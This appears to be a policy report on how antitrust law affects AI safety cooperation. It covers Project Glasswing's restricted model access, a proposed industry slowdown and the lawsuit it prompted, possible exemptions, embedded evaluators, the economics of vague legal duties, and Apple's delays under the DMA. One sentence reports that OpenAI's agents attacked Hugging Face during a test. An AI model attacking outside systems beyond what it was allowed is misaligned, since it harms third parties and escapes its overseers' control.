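In spring 2026, Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws. It instead gave access to Project Glasswing, a consortium of more than 40 companies that maintain important software and infrastructure, on the condition that they used the model only to find and fix such flaws. The members included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the security company CrowdStrike, but not OpenAI, Meta or Oracle.

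Madhavi Singh warned in *ProMarket*, a competition-policy publication, that the arrangement might be a joint refusal to deal, which courts could treat as illegal per se. Google could repair its browser while competing browser makers had to wait. When a similar model later became public, attackers could use it to exploit the flaws still in those competitors' products. CrowdStrike would gain a comparable advantage over smaller security firms.

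Singh's argument depends on who decided to leave those companies out. In *NYNEX v. Discon* (1998), the Supreme Court limited the per se rule on boycotts to cases where direct competitors agree with each other. Singh refers to a collective decision to exclude outsiders, but she also says that Anthropic formed the consortium and that it is unclear how the membership criteria were set. If Anthropic drew up the list alone and each partner only accepted its offer, Anthropic was choosing its own customers, which the law usually permits.

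In *Associated Press* (1945), the Supreme Court found it illegal for the news agency's rules to let member newspapers obstruct applications from their local competitors. The analysis of Glasswing would change if Google had been able to block another browser maker in a similar way, but Singh does not claim that it could.

Even a joint decision would not automatically be illegal. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), where a purchasing cooperative had expelled an office-supply shop, the Court held that the per se rule did not apply unless the cooperative had market power or controlled something the shop needed to compete. Singh's facts are stronger than the shop's, because only the partners had access to a model that Anthropic said had found thousands of vulnerabilities in a single day. A court would still ask whether competitors could find the same flaws with other tools.

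It would probably also consider Anthropic's security reasons. Singh is wary of them, recalling that OpenAI withheld GPT-2 as too dangerous but eventually released it without the predicted large-scale harm. A model that finds exploitable flaws in every major operating system is a much more concrete danger than GPT-2 was. Still, that danger is a better reason for keeping the group small than for choosing any particular members.

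Singh is more persuasive about the consortium's rules than about its existence. "Best practices" is a vague category, and discussions that begin with software flaws could move on to product plans. She wanted the Justice Department to review how long the exclusive access would last, what the partners could share and whether they could use the model to improve their commercial products.

A small security laboratory that Anthropic left out would therefore have a weak claim unless it could show that its competitors helped exclude it. A cautious developer can reduce its risk by choosing partners itself, under published criteria, and giving them no say over who else joins.

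### Agreeing to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and that safety work could not keep up. He was also alarmed by a July incident in which OpenAI's agents, during a test, attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

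Amodei proposed three steps. First, every leading developer would admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what others did. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, the governments of those countries would seek agreements with authoritarian states. He acknowledged that some coordination between companies would be "legally challenging" without government support.

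Under one arrangement Holland & Knight describe, if a model could break into software by itself at a certain success rate, its developer would have to pass specified safety checks before training or releasing it further. The companies could also agree to limit the computing power they use for training. A court could see either rule as an agreement to restrict output, and if it applied the per se rule, the safety rationale would probably not be a defense. The firm's lawyers think an agreement to fund safety research jointly would look very different, provided each developer set its own timetable.

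OpenAI's charter contains an older promise of this kind. If a safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI commits to stop competing with it and start helping it. Felstead points out that a company is free to stop competing on its own, but it can hardly help a rival without the rival's consent. Keeping the promise might therefore require an unlawful agreement. He also notes that the promise's conditions are so vague that OpenAI may never have to act on it.

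Amodei's essay prompted a lawsuit within a week. On 18 September, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in Northern California. They live in Florida and California, as Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports, and want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* reports that they allege the companies agreed to slow development, making their subscriptions less valuable.

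The plaintiffs' main evidence is that the heads of the other three companies publicly endorsed Amodei's proposal the day he published it. They also cite a July statement, signed by senior staff at several laboratories, about how hard it was for any one company to slow down alone. CBS News quotes their argument that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", which is close to the Supreme Court's reasoning about the engineers.

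ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down by itself for safety reasons. They also do not object to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their complaint is about what they call a "shortcut", which "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

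The plaintiffs will have to show an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that alleging similar behavior by competitors isn't enough. Four chief executives praising the same idea on the same day is suggestive, but the reported posts contain no limit, no date and no promise to slow down if the others do. The plaintiffs must also show that subscribers received less than they otherwise would have. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

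The one definite promise OpenAI's Sam Altman made that day was to match Anthropic's offer of employee-like access for independent evaluators. The plaintiffs' theory does not easily cover this promise, because giving evaluators access takes nothing away from subscribers unless it delays a release.

### The missing guidelines

In 2000, the Justice Department and the FTC published general guidelines for companies on working with competitors. The agencies explained how they analysed such arrangements and set out "safety zones" for those unlikely to do harm. They withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 because they considered parts outdated and thought the law had changed. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chairman, voted against the withdrawal. AI Central quotes him as saying later that it had "left millions of businesses in the dark".

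In February 2026, the agencies opened an inquiry into what should replace the guidelines and asked about new technologies and data sharing. The comment period closed in May, and AI Central reported in July that the agencies had not issued a replacement. In September, the Justice Department was considering whether to update the older cybersecurity guidance to cover AI. Antitrust experts were still calling for guidance in November.

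The withdrawal probably matters less to the leading developers than it first appears. The general safety zone covered collaborations whose members together held no more than 20% of the market, and Menlo Ventures estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI each hold more than that. A separate zone for joint research required at least three comparable research efforts outside the collaboration. Two laboratories testing each other's models might have qualified, but a project that included all the leading developers would have struggled to do so. Neither zone covered agreements that are illegal per se.

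Replacing the guidelines with something similar might not help much either. AI Central reports that ICLE, a think tank, asked the agencies to protect research collaborations with a combined market share of up to 25%, which would still be too low to cover Anthropic or OpenAI. Felstead's proposal is more useful to them because he wants guidelines that specifically protect AI safety research. An explicit statement that developers may test each other's unreleased models would settle an issue that market-share thresholds leave unclear.

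### Do developers need an exemption?

Amodei wanted the government to mediate between companies, or at least issue a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety. But government officials can't grant complete protection on their own, and the available protections vary in strength.

| Form of protection | What it does | Can a customer or competitor still sue? |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption passed by Congress | Removes defined conduct from antitrust law | Not under antitrust law, if the statute covers the conduct |
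| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Guarantees the rule of reason for qualifying joint research and, if the partners notify the government, limits damages to actual losses | Yes, but for less money |
| Agency guidance | Explains how officials intend to enforce the law | Yes, though a court may find the guidance persuasive |
| Business review letter | Tells companies whether the Justice Department currently intends to challenge a specific plan | Yes, and the department may also change its mind |

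The research statute could already cover joint safety tests, but it excludes agreements to restrict output. Felstead would amend it to allow temporary pauses tied to specific dangers, such as a newly discovered vulnerability. He also suggests an exemption for sharing information about AI risks, like the one Congress passed for cyber threats in 2015.

A business review letter is narrower but can be quick. Singh notes that during the COVID-19 pandemic the Justice Department issued several to medical suppliers that wanted to work together. Developers might still hesitate to request one because they would have to describe their plans to the officials who could sue them, and the department normally publishes the request.

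The Defense Production Act offers another, little-used route. If the president finds a sufficient threat to national defence, companies can make a voluntary agreement under government supervision and use it as a defence to antitrust claims. This is closer to what Amodei seems to have had in mind than informal mediation is. *Socony-Vacuum* shows the risk of relying on officials' approval without statutory authority.

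That warning could apply to the White House accord of 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement among six companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies also promised to meet regularly and set safety standards, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). President Trump called the accord "morally binding". His support makes a federal lawsuit over the meetings unlikely, but it wouldn't by itself stop subscribers or competitors from suing.

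Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, tried to add an antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow version for AI companies earlier in the year. It is unclear exactly which conduct the exemption would have protected, or whether it is still in the bill. Congress had not finished the bill in late November (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*), so developers could not yet rely on it for protection.

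Felstead makes the best general argument for more protection, which is that even if most safety collaborations would survive in court, a company may avoid them because an investigation would be expensive and embarrassing. The agencies once acknowledged that companies might give up useful collaborations if they thought antitrust law disfavored such work.

OpenAI was less worried. Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety rules but said the companies could begin without an antitrust exemption. A few days later, OpenAI's policy chief Chris Lehane said the company had been working on AI risks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*.

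Altman and Amodei may have had different activities in mind. Comparing safety tests needs much less legal protection than agreeing to limit training. By October, AI companies had gone beyond Amodei's narrow waiver and approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

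Current and former officials were sceptical. Ferguson suspected that established companies wanted regulation and an exemption to keep out competitors. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC before him, said existing laws dealt with dangerous products and contained no exception for AI. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that genuine safety collaboration needs no exemption because it is already legal.

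Stanley Woodward, who now heads that division, also thought the existing framework was adequate. On 17 September, he offered to meet any leading laboratory with a concern and said that none had asked for a meeting. This is some evidence that antitrust law is not a strong deterrent, because a developer could have taken him any specific plan for joint testing that the law was blocking.

But his reassurance also had limits. The subscribers filed their class action the next day, and nothing he had said could have prevented it.

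An antitrust exemption had little support outside government. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reported that lawmakers and smaller technology companies worried it would strengthen the largest developers. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Miller, a lawyer, took a more practical view in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, writing that developers already have several ways to work together, with varying degrees of protection.

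Most of the experts consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, opposed an exemption but thought guidance would help. One conceded that the lack of an exemption might discourage useful cooperation but still preferred not to add another exception to the law. Another said that industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that harm competition. Guidance seems right for testing and vulnerability sharing, where developers mainly need reassurance. It would do little for an agreement to slow down, because guidance can't make an illegal agreement lawful.

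### Evaluators who work with several rivals

When METR assessed four competing developers at once, each company could deal with METR without making any agreement with the others. Holland & Knight make the same point about embedded evaluators, the only part of Amodei's original plan that requires no coordination between competitors.

An evaluator could cause problems by passing information between her clients. The law firm Steptoe describes a similar danger when competitors share an AI tool. If they all enter confidential information, the tool can become a "hub" whose outputs reveal each company's strategy to the others. An embedded evaluator might know when two rivals plan to release their next models. If she told each company that the other would delay its release on the condition that both did, the two could reach an agreement without speaking directly.

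In *Toys "R" Us* (2000), a federal appeals court upheld a finding that a retailer had organised an agreement among toy makers to restrict sales to discount clubs by assuring each that its competitors would do the same. A careless remark by an evaluator would be much weaker evidence, because a plaintiff would still have to show that the developers had reached an understanding.

Confidentiality terms reduce this risk, and most developers already insist on them to protect their secrets. A cautious lawyer might also hide launch dates and training plans from the evaluator, or refuse to admit anyone who also works for a competitor. The evaluator would then lack information she needs, such as the launch date, without which she can't judge whether a safety check will finish before the model's release.

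This is a more plausible way for antitrust law to reduce researchers' access than the fear that admitting one researcher would oblige a developer to admit the next. It would affect embedded evaluators most, because they see plans as well as models. The developer's lawyer could often solve the problem without cutting access, by letting evaluators see the plans but forbidding them to discuss those plans with other clients.

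Developers would face a different risk if they chose evaluators together. The companies that signed the White House accord promised to use outside auditors, and each can hire its own. If they agreed to accept audits only from a short list of firms, an excluded auditor could accuse them of a joint refusal to deal, and would have a stronger case than an evaluator turned away by a single developer.

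The Supreme Court considered a similar arrangement in *Radiant Burners* (1961). A trade association whose members included gas utilities and burner manufacturers tested gas burners. A manufacturer alleged that the association had unfairly refused to approve its burner and that the utilities would not supply gas to customers who used it. The Court allowed the claim to proceed. Developers could lower the risk of a similar claim by using objective criteria and letting any qualified auditor apply.

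Legislation could remove the need for developers to agree on such rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed in November that a federal law require testing, auditing and embedded evaluators. All developers would then be under the same law, and none would need a promise from its rivals before admitting an evaluator.

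## Why might an unclear duty make a developer share less?

A duty to share can discourage sharing if it falls mainly on companies that have already started sharing. A developer that has given outside researchers access then faces more legal risk than one that never has, so refusing everyone looks safer. But if refusing also carries legal risk, the same unclear law may lead the developer to share more.

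### Three reasons to turn researchers away

The most direct worry is that a developer could start sharing access and be unable to stop. Suppose it lets an outside firm inspect a model's internal states. A year later, the work takes up too much staff time, or the firm has begun to sell a competing product, and the developer wants to stop. Its lawyers can't promise that it may, because in *Aspen Skiing* a company lost for ending a voluntary arrangement with a rival. If the developer had refused at the start, it would have no arrangement to end. Wong-Ervin and colleagues argue more generally that companies may never begin to work together if the law could stop them from adjusting the arrangement once it proved costly.

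They also quote the economist Dennis Carlton, who expects that forcing companies to deal with each other will produce only inefficiency, because companies that would both gain from cooperating already have a reason to do so. This argument is less convincing for safety research, because much of the benefit of finding a dangerous flaw goes to the public. A developer may therefore refuse access even when the benefits to society would easily outweigh the drawbacks.

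A developer might also worry that if it gives one evaluator access, the next applicant will demand the same, and it will have to explain why that applicant's case differs. It can avoid this by refusing everyone. European lawyers have had more reason to warn about such demands since *Android Auto*, which made it harder for a dominant company to refuse access to a platform it had built for outsiders.

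Finally, the lawyers may be unable to say how big the risk is. A company can budget for a likely loss of $1 million. But if its lawyers can say only that the loss could be anywhere from nothing to several hundred million, a cautious manager puts off deciding whether to grant access. A two-month delay may have the same effect as a refusal for a researcher who wants to test a model before release.

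Raskolnikov (2017), in *Probabilistic Compliance*, cites a case in which lawyers' doubts ended a far larger deal. Two American pipeline companies, Energy Transfer and Williams, had planned a $33 billion merger that depended on a law firm's opinion about its tax treatment. The firm would not give the opinion, and in 2016 a Delaware court let Energy Transfer withdraw. By then Energy Transfer no longer wanted the merger, so the firm's doubts also served its interests.

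Clarifying a law can take a long time. Raskolnikov describes how American tax officials took ten years and three attempts to interpret the phrase "substantial business activities" before settling on a simple 25% threshold. AI developers would release and replace several generations of models in that time.

### The economics of unclear rules

*Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1986) helped to found the economic study of vague laws. An earlier working paper, *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985), sets out the model and illustrates it with a railway whose engines throw sparks into neighbouring fields.

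Let x be the fire risk that the railway creates. B(x) is what it gains by running that risk, for instance by spending less on spark arresters, and L(x) is the expected harm to its neighbours. F(x) is the chance that a court will decide the risk was unreasonably high, in which case the railway pays for all the harm. Its expected gain is:

P(x) = B(x) − F(x)L(x)

Call the level of risk that is best for the railway and its neighbours together x\*. Starting from there, a small increase in risk changes the railway's expected gain at this rate, where a prime means how fast a quantity rises with x:

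[1 − F(x\*)]L′(x\*) − F′(x\*)L(x\*)

The first part is positive because a court may not hold the railway liable, so the railway expects to pay for only some of the extra harm. The second part is negative because extra sparks raise the chance that the railway will have to pay for everything. The railway takes too much risk if the first part is larger, and is too careful if the second is larger. Calfee and Craswell show that it can be too careful even when courts are right on average and err equally often in both directions.

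American antitrust plaintiffs can win triple damages, which strengthens the incentive to be cautious. The expression becomes [1 − 3F(x\*)]L′(x\*) − 3F′(x\*)L(x\*), and both terms are negative once the chance of liability exceeds one-third. A developer accused of breaking a duty to deal would rarely face a chance that high, so its caution would depend more on how sharply the chance rose with its own conduct.

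This theory supports a prediction of less sharing only because a developer can avoid a duty to deal by never starting to deal, much as a railway could avoid claims by running fewer trains. Once a developer has given an evaluator access, the theory predicts more sharing. Complying then means continuing to deal, so an overly cautious developer would keep working with the evaluator for longer than the law required. Calfee and Craswell do not model the choice of whether to start dealing, although they mention Steven Shavell's work on how stricter spark rules would reduce the number of trains.

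### A worked example

In this example, which uses illustrative figures, giving an outside firm access is worth $3 million to the developer, through a better-tested model and more trust from customers, and costs $1 million in staff time and security. With no legal risk, the developer gains $2 million and agrees to give access.

Now suppose there is a 0.3 chance that the developer will later want to end the access. If it does, there is a 0.05 chance that a court will find this unlawful, at a cost of 200. The expected legal cost is 0.3 × 0.05 × 200 = 3. Access is now worth 3 − 1 − 3 = −1, while refusing is worth 0, so the developer refuses.

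Suppose next that a developer that refuses at the outset has a 0.02 chance of losing 100. Refusing is then worth −2 and giving access is worth −1, so the developer shares, even though it expects to lose money either way.

The result is sensitive to each number:

| Situation | Value of admitting | Value of refusing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No legal risk | 2 | 0 | Admit |
| Ending access may be unlawful | −1 | 0 | Refuse |
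| Refusing at the outset may be unlawful too | −1 | −2 | Admit |
| Only ending is risky, but a fixed end date cuts the chance of wanting to stop early to 0.1 | 1 | 0 | Admit |
| Only ending is risky, but the researcher is not a rival, which cuts the chance of an unlawful ending to 0.005 | 1.7 | 0 | Admit |

The refusal also depends on the assumption that a developer that wants to end access will do so whatever the risk. Ending it has an expected cost of 0.05 × 200 = 10. If putting up with an unwanted evaluator would cost only 4, the developer would do better to let her stay. The expected cost of getting stuck with her is then 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, and access is still worth 0.8.

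The developer would refuse at the start only if the harm from putting up with the evaluator exceeded about 6.7. Harm that large would usually require something serious, such as a leak, and a leak would also give the developer a good legal reason to end access. The fear of being unable to end access is therefore weaker than the first calculation suggests.

In this example, whether clearer law would help depends on its content. A clear right to stop would make access worth 2. A clear duty to continue would make it worth 0.8 if continuing cost 4, but −1 if continuing cost 10. In that last case, the developer would refuse access, as it did when the law was vague.

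### How realistic are the assumptions?

An unclear duty discourages sharing only if the people who decide about access think the legal risk is real. Plaintiffs almost never win refusal-to-deal cases in the United States, so a 0.05 chance looks like an overestimate for most researchers there. But even a lawsuit that the developer wins can be expensive and embarrassing. A lawyer who advises against an arrangement also takes little personal risk, since few people will blame her for research that never happened.

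Raskolnikov gives reasons to think that this caution fades. Lawyers who face the same vague rule often settle on a shared reading even without official guidance, and their clients then press them to accept less and less effort to comply as enough. If this happens with access agreements, lawyers will probably be most cautious about the first agreements of a new kind, such as those for embedded evaluators.

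Raskolnikov also finds it plausible to treat large multinational companies as indifferent to risk, because their shareholders can spread their money across many companies. Such a company would decide based on the average outcome, so a wide range of possible losses would not by itself make it delay. The managers who sign the agreement can't spread their careers this way, so they may be more cautious than the shareholders would like.

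Baker and Raskolnikov argue in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* that when a rule becomes vaguer, a rational company changes its efforts to comply only slightly. It loses more from the greater chance that a regulator will object, which is why large companies lobby for clear rules and sometimes accept less favourable ones to get them. A developer worried about a duty to deal might therefore limit an agreement more often than refuse one, perhaps by offering queries instead of fine-tuning. It would also have reason to ask for clarification. However, the antitrust exemption that AI companies sought in autumn 2026 concerned a coordinated slowdown, not access for researchers.

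An end date removes much of the problem, because the developer can let a four-month pilot expire instead of terminating it. The protection is incomplete, however. The ski companies in Aspen negotiated their joint ticket season by season, and the larger one still lost in court after it refused to continue. A developer that renewed the same pilot five times could face a similar argument. The developer can specify in the agreement that the evaluator has no right to renewal, but such a clause does not bind a competition authority.

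The argument is weakest for researchers who do not compete with the developer, since the duty to deal hardly ever protects them. Their losses are also small. A university group that lost access might claim $200,000 in wasted salaries, or $600,000 after the damages are tripled. With the other figures in the example unchanged, the expected legal cost of admitting the group would be $9,000, far too little to change a decision about a frontier model. A European fine need not be proportional to the researcher's loss, but the app maker in *Android Auto* was a competitor.

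A developer might still refuse a nonprofit access for fear that admitting it would strengthen a rival's claim. The developer could reduce that risk by keeping a separate programme for noncommercial safety research, with published conditions that a rival would not meet.

### Telling legal fear from secrecy and cost

Developers also refuse access to protect trade secrets and save staff time. Those motives often lead to the same decisions as fear of legal duties, but they should lead to different decisions in some situations.

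| Situation | A developer that fears a legal duty | A developer that fears leaks | A developer that wants to save money |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival and a nonprofit ask for access that reveals no secrets | Refuses the rival more often | Treats them alike | Treats them alike |
| An existing arrangement becomes a burden | Hesitates to end it early | Ends it if leaks become more likely | Ends it promptly |
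| An evaluator needs a year | Offers several short agreements without a promise to renew | Limits what she can see | Limits staff time |
| The same request comes from Europe and the United States | Is more cautious in Europe | Treats them alike | Treats them alike |
| The evaluator offers to pay | May prefer to give access free | Has no strong preference | Accepts payment |

The prediction about payment follows from *Aspen Skiing*, because a developer that ends free access gives up no profit.

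Refusals to rivals are poor evidence on their own, because a company that fears leaks would also keep competitors away from its unreleased models. Comparing how a developer treats rivals and nonprofits is more useful when the access is limited. If it lets nonprofits run ordinary queries but refuses a company that sells competing monitoring software, fear of leaks is a less likely reason.

Short pilots and termination clauses are similarly ambiguous evidence of legal worry, because companies usually try out new arrangements briefly and nearly every commercial contract includes terms for ending it. A statement that access gives the evaluator no right to renewal and sets no precedent for other applicants would be stronger evidence, because it addresses the two legal worries directly.

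The most useful prediction may be that a developer afraid of legal duties would be slow both to grant access and to end it. Anthropic abruptly cut off OpenAI and Windsurf in 2025, which doesn't fit this prediction. Both were rivals, and a company that expected trouble from ending access would probably have moved more carefully.

### Apple's delayed features in Europe

Apple provides a possible parallel outside safety research. It has repeatedly withheld new features from customers in the European Union and blamed its duty under the Digital Markets Act to open them to competitors on equal terms. The law applies to the largest technology platforms, including the operating systems of the iPhone and iPad but not the Mac's.

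In June 2024, Apple said it did not expect to release three features in the EU that year, including Apple Intelligence (its set of AI tools) and iPhone Mirroring (which lets people use their phone from a Mac). Apple blamed "regulatory uncertainties" in a statement reproduced in Macfarlanes' *Digital Markets Act casts uncertainty over EU launch of Apple Intelligence*. It feared that the Digital Markets Act could force it to weaken its customers' privacy and security.

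Apple Intelligence reached the EU in April 2025, but iPhone Mirroring did not. AppleInsider, citing the French publication Numerama, reported that unnamed Apple officials said the obstacle was the company's uncertainty about what the law would require of it, not a technical problem.

This is close to the fear of starting something that cannot be undone. iDrop News' *Apple Confirms EU Digital Markets Act Is Blocking New iPhone Features* describes Apple as unwilling to remove existing features for Europeans but willing to withhold new ones that it might have to open to competitors. A developer with the same worry would keep its current evaluators but admit no new ones.

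Apple's explanation soon changed. Apple (2025) told customers in September 2025 that it had to make certain features work on other companies' products before releasing them in Europe, and that this took a lot of engineering. One was Live Translation, which translates conversations through Apple's AirPods earphones. Apple was now complaining about the work required by a duty it understood, rather than about uncertainty over what the duty was. It also asked the EU to repeal the Act, but the European Commission, which enforces it, refused (Fortune, 2025).

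By early November, Apple had announced that Live Translation would reach the EU the next month. Apple (2025) again attributed the delay to engineering work the Act required. A blog post, *AirPods Live Translation Expands to the EU* (2025), questioned this because Apple had not explained the work and did not seem to have opened the feature to other companies' earphones. The feature might have been unfinished, or Apple might have staged the conflict to turn people against the law.

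The largest dispute concerns Siri AI, a new version of Apple's voice assistant. In June, Apple announced in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) that Europeans would not get it on the iPhone or iPad. Apple objected to giving competing assistants direct access to private data and control over other apps. It had offered to build an intermediary that those assistants could work through, and to introduce it over 18 months while Siri AI was already on sale.

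The Commission disputed that account. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only", according to ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026). He said Apple had merely asked for an 18-month exemption, during which no other assistant would have had an equal chance. Apple's chief executive Tim Cook and the EU's technology chief Henna Virkkunen spoke by video on 30 June. The talks, described as constructive in Stanciuc (2026), *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold 'constructive' talks*, did not settle the matter. In October, Heute's *Apple-KI* cited a Bloomberg journalist who thought Apple would release the product in late March 2027 at best.

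Mac owners in the EU, meanwhile, got Siri AI in September 2026. *Darum kommt die neue Apple-KI nicht nach Europa* (Schick, 2026) attributes this to the Mac's exemption from the Act. Apple released the same assistant in the same countries, so neither language nor general European privacy law can easily explain why it withheld the iPhone version. This is good evidence that a duty to share changed a company's decision. It is weaker evidence about uncertainty, because the Commission had by then rejected Apple's specific proposals, and Apple was objecting to what it had learned about the duty.

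A company that was bargaining with regulators might make the same choice. In 2024 Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition chief, took Apple's announcement as an admission that it was finding another way to disable competition. Open Web Advocacy, which campaigns for browser competition, called Apple's decision to withhold features a bluff. It argued that Apple would sometimes delay a token feature to make the law look harmful but would not seriously risk its European iPhone sales.

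Other observers were less certain. *Apple's new DMA criticism, EU-only feature delays, and what's next*, which sympathises with the company, considers it more plausible that Apple mostly wanted to explain the delays to its customers. In *Stick to Stick Combat*, Siegler thought that launching under unclear rules would be foolish and that Apple also knew the delay gave it leverage. He noted that holding back did Apple little harm at first, since many of the AI features were not due until the following year and would initially work only in English. Siri AI also began in English, so delaying it hurt Apple less too.

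Siegler's reading seems the most convincing, but its bargaining half applies less well to safety researchers. Millions of iPhone owners know which features they are missing and may blame the EU, but few people hear when a developer turns down an evaluator, so a quiet refusal puts no pressure on regulators. A developer that publicly blamed competition law while lobbying for an exemption would deserve more suspicion. The Mac example suggests checking its explanation by seeing whether it gives the same access where the duty does not apply.

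## How can the effect on developers be measured?

No study has yet measured whether legal uncertainty leads AI developers to give safety researchers less access. The nearest research is on how companies respond when outsiders ask to search their products for security flaws, and on whether fear of competition law stops businesses from working together on climate change. The same methods could work for AI developers, though each would miss part of the effect.

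### What would a study need to observe?

A list of the researchers whom developers admitted leaves out everyone they turned away, so a study would have to start from requests. For each one, it would need to record:

- who asked, and whether they compete with the developer;
- what access they wanted, and for how long;
- whether the developer granted, narrowed, refused or ignored the request, and whether it later ended the access early;
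- what reason the developer gave, and when it first wrote that reason down.

The access levels defined by Charnock and colleagues could be used to measure how much a developer narrows a researcher's request. For example, a researcher who asks to fine-tune a model (AL2) but is only allowed to query it (AL1) gets one level less than requested. It also matters when the developer gave its reason for narrowing access, because people often find reasons for a decision after making it.

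Very little evidence of this effect is public. Developers announce which evaluators they admit but not which they reject. Rejected researchers may keep quiet because they hope to apply again, and others never apply because they expect a refusal. Staff at the developer also drop some ideas before a lawyer sees them. In comments published by the British government, the In House Lawyers Competition Law Association said that staff who assume competition law makes a joint climate project risky may drop the idea without asking for advice.

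The reasons developers give for refusing access can overstate or understate the role of legal concerns. A developer that doesn't trust an applicant might say its lawyers advised against access, because she can't check that and it offends her less than the truth would. A developer that fears setting a precedent might instead blame a shortage of staff, because a rival could later quote a written admission in court.

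"Legal reasons" is also too broad a category. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) says that leading developers withhold their training data partly because of legal risk. That risk is probably of lawsuits over what the data contains, such as copyrighted books, which has nothing to do with a duty to share.

### Surveys of lawyers and evaluators

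The simplest method is to ask the people involved. In 2016, the Awareness and Adoption Group, convened by the US telecommunications agency NTIA, surveyed 414 security researchers and 285 technology companies about how they report and handle software flaws (*Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions*). Of the researchers, 60% named the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a company to disclose a flaw, but 92% generally did so. The group concluded that fear of legal action was "not a barrier per se", though it might lead researchers to depart from their usual practice.

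A survey of AI developers could show the same pattern, in which most lawyers worry about a duty to deal but hardly any requests fail because of it. The NTIA group also recruited respondents through the press, social media and personal contacts, and warned that they probably had more experience with the subject than most.

A year later, *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* (Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues, 2017) used a less leading question format. The team, from the University of California, San Diego, invited 1,369 people from security mailing lists and got 110 usable responses. Participants rated five possible reasons for having decided not to study a product. Four were decoys, such as a lack of computing equipment, included to make the team's interest in the fifth, legal concerns, less obvious.

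More than 38% of participants agreed that legal concerns had stopped them from studying a particular target. Participants were 1.5 times as likely to agree strongly with this reason as with the average decoy reason. About half had feared legal action at some point, 22% had received a legal threat, and two people had faced a lawsuit. The decoys make these results more believable, but only 8% of those invited gave usable answers, and people who had been in legal trouble may have been more willing to reply.

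Such threats continue. *Under Pressure* (Doe and Whittaker, 2026) reports a pilot survey in which half of the journalists and security researchers surveyed had received at least one. But all these surveys concern researchers' fears rather than developers'.

Surveys about climate cooperation come closer, because they ask companies about competition law. Linklaters' *Competition Law remains a barrier to sustainability collaborations* reports on a survey of over 500 sustainability professionals in Britain, the United States, France, Germany and the Netherlands. Of these, 60% said that fear of breaking competition rules and of litigation still put them off collaborating. Linklaters is a law firm that advises on those rules, so it benefits if the problem looks serious.

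Accounts of the headline figure also differ, which makes it less reliable. Another of the firm's pages, *Competition law and sustainability collaborations*, gives it as 57%. *Corporates cite litigation fears as reasons for poor uptake of ESG collaboration*, an article in the trade publication edie, reports that 60% had paused or cancelled initiatives, which is a much stronger claim than that they were put off.

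Responsible Investor's *US antitrust chilling effect yet to spread to corporates, survey suggests* reports that American companies in the survey were no more likely than European ones to back out, although American plaintiffs can claim triple damages. This result doesn't fit a simple account in which greater legal risk makes companies more likely to back out.

A survey of AI developers should therefore ask about particular decisions rather than whether competition law worries them. It could ask staff to describe the last three access requests they refused or narrowed, then rate a list of reasons in random order, including competition law, security, staff time and trade secrets. It should include the staff who handle requests as well as the lawyers, since some requests never reach a lawyer.

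The main difficulty is that few people could say whether legal uncertainty led a developer to withhold access. The five largest American developers may have only a handful of competition lawyers who have considered a researcher's request, and colleagues could easily identify them from their answers. Evaluators are easier to find, but they know only what the developer told them about its reasons.

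### Contracts and published policies

Researchers could also collect access agreements and record which terms each one contains. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) lists what an agreement should settle, including the evaluator's access, independence and protection from legal liability, and the handling of confidential information. A study could add to that list clauses that rule out any right to renewal or any precedent for other applicants. If such clauses became more common after a ruling like *Android Auto*, the developers' lawyers were probably responding to it.

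However, contracts exist only where a developer agreed to give access, so they can show that developers limited access but not that they refused it. Most are confidential. A limited agreement may also reflect the cost of negotiating more than fear of legal risk. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* acknowledges that working out legal protections makes agreements more complex and costly for both sides.

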